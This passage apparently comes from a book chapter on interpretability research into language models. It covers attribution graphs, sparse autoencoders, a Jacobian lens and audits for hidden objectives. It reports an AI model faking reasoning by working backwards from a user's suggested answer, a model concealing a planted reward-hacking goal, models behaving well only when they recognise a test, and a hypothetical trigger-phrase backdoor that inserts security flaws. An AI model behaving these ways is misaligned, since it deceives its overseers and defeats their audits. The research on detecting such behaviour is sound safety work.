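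### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Claude is a transformer, a type of neural network. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer reads this list and adds to it. Attention layers move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons process the information at each token separately.

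Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so trying to label each neuron by collecting the texts that activate it usually fails. Researchers suspect that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. They call this superposition.

Two neurons are enough to illustrate it. Suppose they have to represent three concepts:

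| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Rabbits | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Addition | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A value of −0.5 in neuron 1 could mean rabbits or addition, so nobody can label that neuron. The two neurons' values together identify the concept if the text involves only one of the three concepts. If all three were equally active, they would cancel out, so superposition works best when few concepts are active at a time.

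A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts the neurons' values x into a much longer list of feature activities f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the features. Training minimises

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ fᵢ

Here x̂ is the rebuilt version, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Activities can't be negative.

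Suppose the two neurons have the values 2 and 0. Two units of Texas would give exactly these values, but so would three units of Texas, one of rabbits and one of addition. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first description and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the first. The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly wrong, because using 1.95 units of Texas instead of two lowers the total loss from 0.2 to 0.1975.

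A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the network's activity rather than starting with a list of concepts. Researchers label the features afterwards by reading texts that activate them.

### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder shows which features are active, but not how one leads to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that each feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. They therefore explored transcoders, which learn to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, using sparse features instead of the neurons.

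Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises

loss = Σ ‖y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c · ‖Wᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The first sum covers the layers, where y_ℓ is the output of the neurons in layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the transcoder's approximation of it. The second sum covers the features, where aᵢ is a feature's activity, ‖Wᵢ‖ is the size of its outgoing weights and c is a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty is roughly a count of the active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, and an average of 235 were active at each token.

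To trace a single prompt, the researchers proceed as follows.

1. They run the prompt through Claude and record its attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others. They hold these patterns fixed.
2. They replace the neurons with the transcoder's features. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output, they add the difference as an "error node", so that the final output matches Claude's exactly.
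3. They compute how strongly each active feature pushes each later one, by multiplying its activity by the weight of the connection. A feature with an activity of 4 and a connection of 0.5 contributes 2.
4. They delete the features and connections that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.
5. They label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.

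The result is an attribution graph. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the contributions to a feature add up, as the scores do in the pneumonia model. But the pneumonia model has 56 terms, whereas a graph for one short prompt often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, even after the deletions.

The graph describes the replacement model, whose output matches Claude's only because the error nodes make up the difference. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test each graph by changing features in Claude itself and checking whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts. This is a more specific test than randomising a network's weights to see whether a heat map changes.

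### How Claude added 36 and 59

The graph for this sum contains separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit.

| Stage | Approximate size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the numbers | One is near 36 and the other near 60 | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Combining them | "Near 36 plus near 60" | "6 plus 9" |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

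The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision, which helps narrow down the size.

The "6 plus 9" features work like entries in a memorised addition table. Claude needs this step because a single feature can't detect a particular sum directly from the two numbers. A feature adds a score for the first number, u, to a score for the second, v, and becomes active if the total is positive. Suppose one feature responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Then u(1) + v(4) and u(2) + v(3) would both be positive, and so would their total. But that total also equals u(1) + v(3) plus u(2) + v(4), so at least one of those two sums must be positive. The feature would also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5.

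To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activity of one group of features at a time.

| Features reversed | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Ends in 6" | Claude answers 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 |
| "Ends in 9" | Claude answers 91, although 6 and 6 would give 92 |
| Approximate size of either number | The size path is disrupted, but the last-digit path isn't |
| "6 plus 9" | The likely answers spread over a range of about five |

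These results support the claim that Claude handles size and last digit separately. The answer of 98 seems to fit the details of this explanation closely, but 91 doesn't, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

Better evidence for the "6 plus 9" features comes from text without any sums. They were active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where Claude had to predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the prediction changed to 1998.

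Claude's account of the sum was therefore a post-hoc explanation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic separately, as training adjusted its weights until the answers were right. Claude's explanation is partly correct, since the method it describes and the one in the graph both combine 6 and 9, but it describes carrying a 1 where the graph shows a rough sum.

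### Diagnoses and unfaithful reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues traced many other prompts, including one about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which help to activate features for Austin. The Dallas features also activate the Austin features directly. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude's output changed to "Sacramento".

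The researchers also asked Claude which other symptom to ask about in a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache. Claude suggested visual disturbances. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active although the prompt did not mention the condition. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed these features, Claude instead suggested loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct disorder.

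A doctor could check this reasoning much as they can check the scores in an additive model. But the graph covers only one patient, with textbook symptoms. For another patient, who had swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude was comparing diagnoses.

Tracing can also expose unfaithful reasoning. In some prompts, a user gave Claude a hard calculation and suggested an answer. Claude's written steps looked like an independent calculation, but the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, choosing an intermediate value that would lead to it.

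### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even these cover only a small part of what the model does. A trained reader can sometimes spot the main mechanism in ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing it takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words. At two hours per prompt, a hundred prompts would take a person 200 hours, and a commercial model answers far more than a hundred prompts every minute.

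The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. The graphs don't necessarily explain the other 78.3 per cent of the computation, because small errors can matter a great deal and build up over the layers. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a transcoder without error nodes in a much smaller, 18-layer model. It predicted the same next token as the original model in half of the test cases. They had left out the easiest cases, so the figure may understate how well the replacement works on ordinary text.

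Some of the failures have known causes. Because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, a graph can't explain why Claude attends to one word and not another. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that Claude predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not how Claude picked it out. When a request for malicious software was written with scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes over the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led Claude to refuse.

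Labels are another source of error. Even for addition, where the researchers could check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers up to 99, they mislabeled features when they relied on sample texts alone. For example, they mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for one that meant "the sum ends in 5". Features for less precise concepts, such as a reason to refuse a request, must be much harder to label. Features can also be too narrow. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and no single feature was active for all of them.

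The transcoder may also produce the right output through different steps from the model's. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model whose workings are known. If A activates B and B activates C, the transcoder may represent this as two separate links, from A to B and from A to C. The sparsity penalty can encourage this, presumably because one feature that writes to several layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the problem in real language models, where transcoders confined to single layers sometimes give a very different explanation of the same behaviour.

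Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar effect on a prompt that pairs capitals with countries. Single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read but could hide steps that occur in the model. When the researchers changed a feature, the replacement model predicted the effect on Claude fairly well one layer later but much less well many layers later.

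Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets outside researchers draw attribution graphs for several models with public weights. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other groups have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such graphs.

### Comparing features with simple probes

A method that finds interesting mechanisms may still be less useful than a simpler one. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a test of this on detecting harmful requests. The team compared ordinary linear probes, which apply logistic regression to a network's internal activity and are trained on labelled examples, with probes that used the features of a sparse autoencoder as inputs. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of request that were missing from their training data.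 The feature-based probes were clearly worse on those requests. The team concluded that it should put less work into sparse autoencoders.

The comparison with probes is a fair test of sparse autoencoders as detectors of a known category, but it doesn't measure their ability to reveal features that nobody thought to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of something a person already suspects. TCAV, which tests an image classifier for named concepts, has the same limitation.

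Later in 2025 the DeepMind team said it would give up full reverse engineering as its main goal. Instead, it would work on problems where it could measure progress on a practical task, starting with the simplest method that might succeed.

### Searching for a planted objective

One such task is to find out whether a model has an objective its developers don't know about. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers published an exercise in which they trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. For instance, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, because it had learned that reward models give such recipes higher grades. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model.

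The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried to provoke revealing behaviour. According to Anthropic, the model tended not to disclose its goal when people asked directly, but some of its internal features were clearly about satisfying the flawed reward models.

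The exercise suggests that access matters, but the unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which made the difference. One team's failure could also be partly bad luck. Searching the data worked because the training texts described the flaws in reward models. An objective that emerged from training without anyone writing about it might leave no such trace.

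Lindsey and colleagues later traced a model with this objective and found that the relevant features were active in every conversation, even those unrelated to reward models. An auditor might therefore notice such an objective without guessing which question would trigger it.

### Training a network to be readable

OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to read, as Rudin had recommended for high-stakes decisions. In November 2025, its researchers presented small transformers in which almost all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero during training.

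The researchers then chose simple tasks in Python code, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed every part of the network that the task didn't need. In the circuit that remained for quotation marks, one neuron detects that there is a mark and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the text. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those for the same tasks in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

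The tradeoff for readability was much worse here than in the pneumonia model. OpenAI's researchers estimated that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. Larger sparse networks offered a better balance between ability and readability, but the researchers hadn't managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of parameters, and large language models have billions or more. The readable circuits also covered only the chosen tasks, so a person who understood all of them still wouldn't understand the whole network.

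### Words the model is ready to say

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), which describes the Jacobian lens. This method lists the words that a model's internal state would tend to make it output, now or later in the text. It doesn't need a transcoder or labels.

To build the lens, the researchers measure how a tiny change in the residual stream at one layer affects the last layer, at the same token and all later ones. The measurements for a single text form a table called a Jacobian. The researchers average these tables over a thousand texts to get one table for each layer, J_ℓ. The lens is then

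scores = softmax(U · norm(J_ℓ · h_ℓ))

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, U is the table that the model itself uses to turn its last layer into a score for every token, and norm and softmax rescale the numbers. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. If a change in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 3 in one text and not at all in 19 others, it raises it by only 0.15 on average. A direction ranks high for a word only if it tends to promote that word in many contexts.

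Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, leaving everything else unchanged. For example, a state with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant". After the swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

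Gurnee and colleagues repeated such swaps on 50 questions that require an unspoken intermediate step. The answer changed as predicted in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent for the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the remaining cases, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the lens may have captured the intermediate step poorly.

They use "J-space" for the part of a model's state that a few of these word directions, usually at most 25, can describe. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal activity. To test whether J-space has a special role, they took full representations of various concepts, obtained without the lens, and split each into its J-space part and the remainder. They then swapped one part at a time.

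| Task | What counts as success | J-space part swapped | Remainder swapped | Remainder swapped, J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the item you are thinking of | New item among the five likeliest words | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Answer a two-step question | New answer is the likeliest | 61% | 28% | 6% |

The J-space part had most of the effect even though it made up only about 6 to 7 per cent of the representation in the first task and 10 to 15 per cent in the second. The last column shows that the remainder lost most of its effect when the researchers stopped it from influencing the J-space. Much of that effect must therefore have passed through the J-space.

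The paper's title refers to a theory in neuroscience that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude has a mechanism with a similar function, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond for its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They include the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory and responded in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

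### Computation outside the lens

What a model can do without using the J-space matters to an auditor. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal state. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

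In another experiment, Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke the lines in about the right places, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A model can therefore use information that the lens doesn't show, at least for routine tasks.

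The lens also works with single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several words, although the researchers are developing extensions for this. A person still has to interpret the list. When labelling features, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but they generally found human labels more reliable.

The lens has nevertheless produced useful results in audits. In a model trained to score highly with flawed reward models, it listed "reward" and "bias". In a model trained to write malicious code, it listed "secretly" and "trick". These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew how the models had been trained, which makes revealing words easier to recognise.

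In some safety tests, the lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had classified the situation as a test. When the researchers removed these words from the model's internal state, it sometimes behaved maliciously, which it had not done before. An auditor who saw only its ordinary answers would have judged it safer than it was.

Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to guide training. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without any interruption, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing these words from its internal state largely undid the improvement, so they helped cause it. But if developers train models in ways that make such words appear in the lens, auditors will have less reason to treat them as a sign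 of good behaviour.

### Can inspection show that a danger is absent?

Finding a dangerous mechanism in a model is evidence that it exists, especially if an intervention confirms it. A search that finds none is much weaker evidence that none exists, because the method may have missed one. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the method finds dangerous mechanisms when they are present.

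Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a probability p of 10 per cent that a model has some dangerous property. The inspection detects such a property with probability d and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The probability only falls from 10 to about 7.2 per cent if the detection rate is 30 per cent, but it falls to about 0.6 per cent if the rate is 95 per cent. Nobody knows the real rate. Researchers can estimate it for objectives they have planted, but an objective that arises by itself may be harder to find, particularly if the model behaves differently under inspection.

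Optimists expect the detection rate to rise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in April 2025 that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The features in the model with the planted objective were active in every conversation, so an auditor wouldn't have needed to ask the right question to see them. The J-space is a more general reason for hope. When researchers suppressed it, Claude still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. If a harmful plan requires that kind of reasoning, it may have to pass through a small part of the model that people can monitor.

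Sceptics can answer that a harmful behaviour needn't involve a plan. A model might insert a security flaw into code whenever a certain phrase appears, as a routine response that bypasses the J-space, as the line breaks did. Attribution graphs normally show only active features, and the relevant features would be inactive in every conversation without the phrase. An auditor would have to try the right phrase or examine all the general connections in the model, most of which Ameisen and colleagues found hard to understand. Faster computers alone may not solve this, because even simple questions about all of a network's possible inputs can be intractable in the worst case.

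Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in May 2025 that interpretability won't reliably detect a deceptive model. He didn't think behavioural tests would be reliable either, and recommended using both because they may fail in different cases. The tests in which Claude recognised that the situation was fictional support this advice, since the lens revealed a problem that wasn't visible in Claude's answers.

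Anthropic's own researchers largely agree with the sceptics about present methods. Lindsey and colleagues write that failing to find problems would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, because there would be a significant chance that they had missed something. They hope to make detection more likely by fixing known gaps, such as the missing explanation of attention. A reader can establish that race isn't an input to a list of three rules just by reading it, but an auditor who finds no sign of a hidden objective in a language model still has to ask how likely the search was to find one if it existed.
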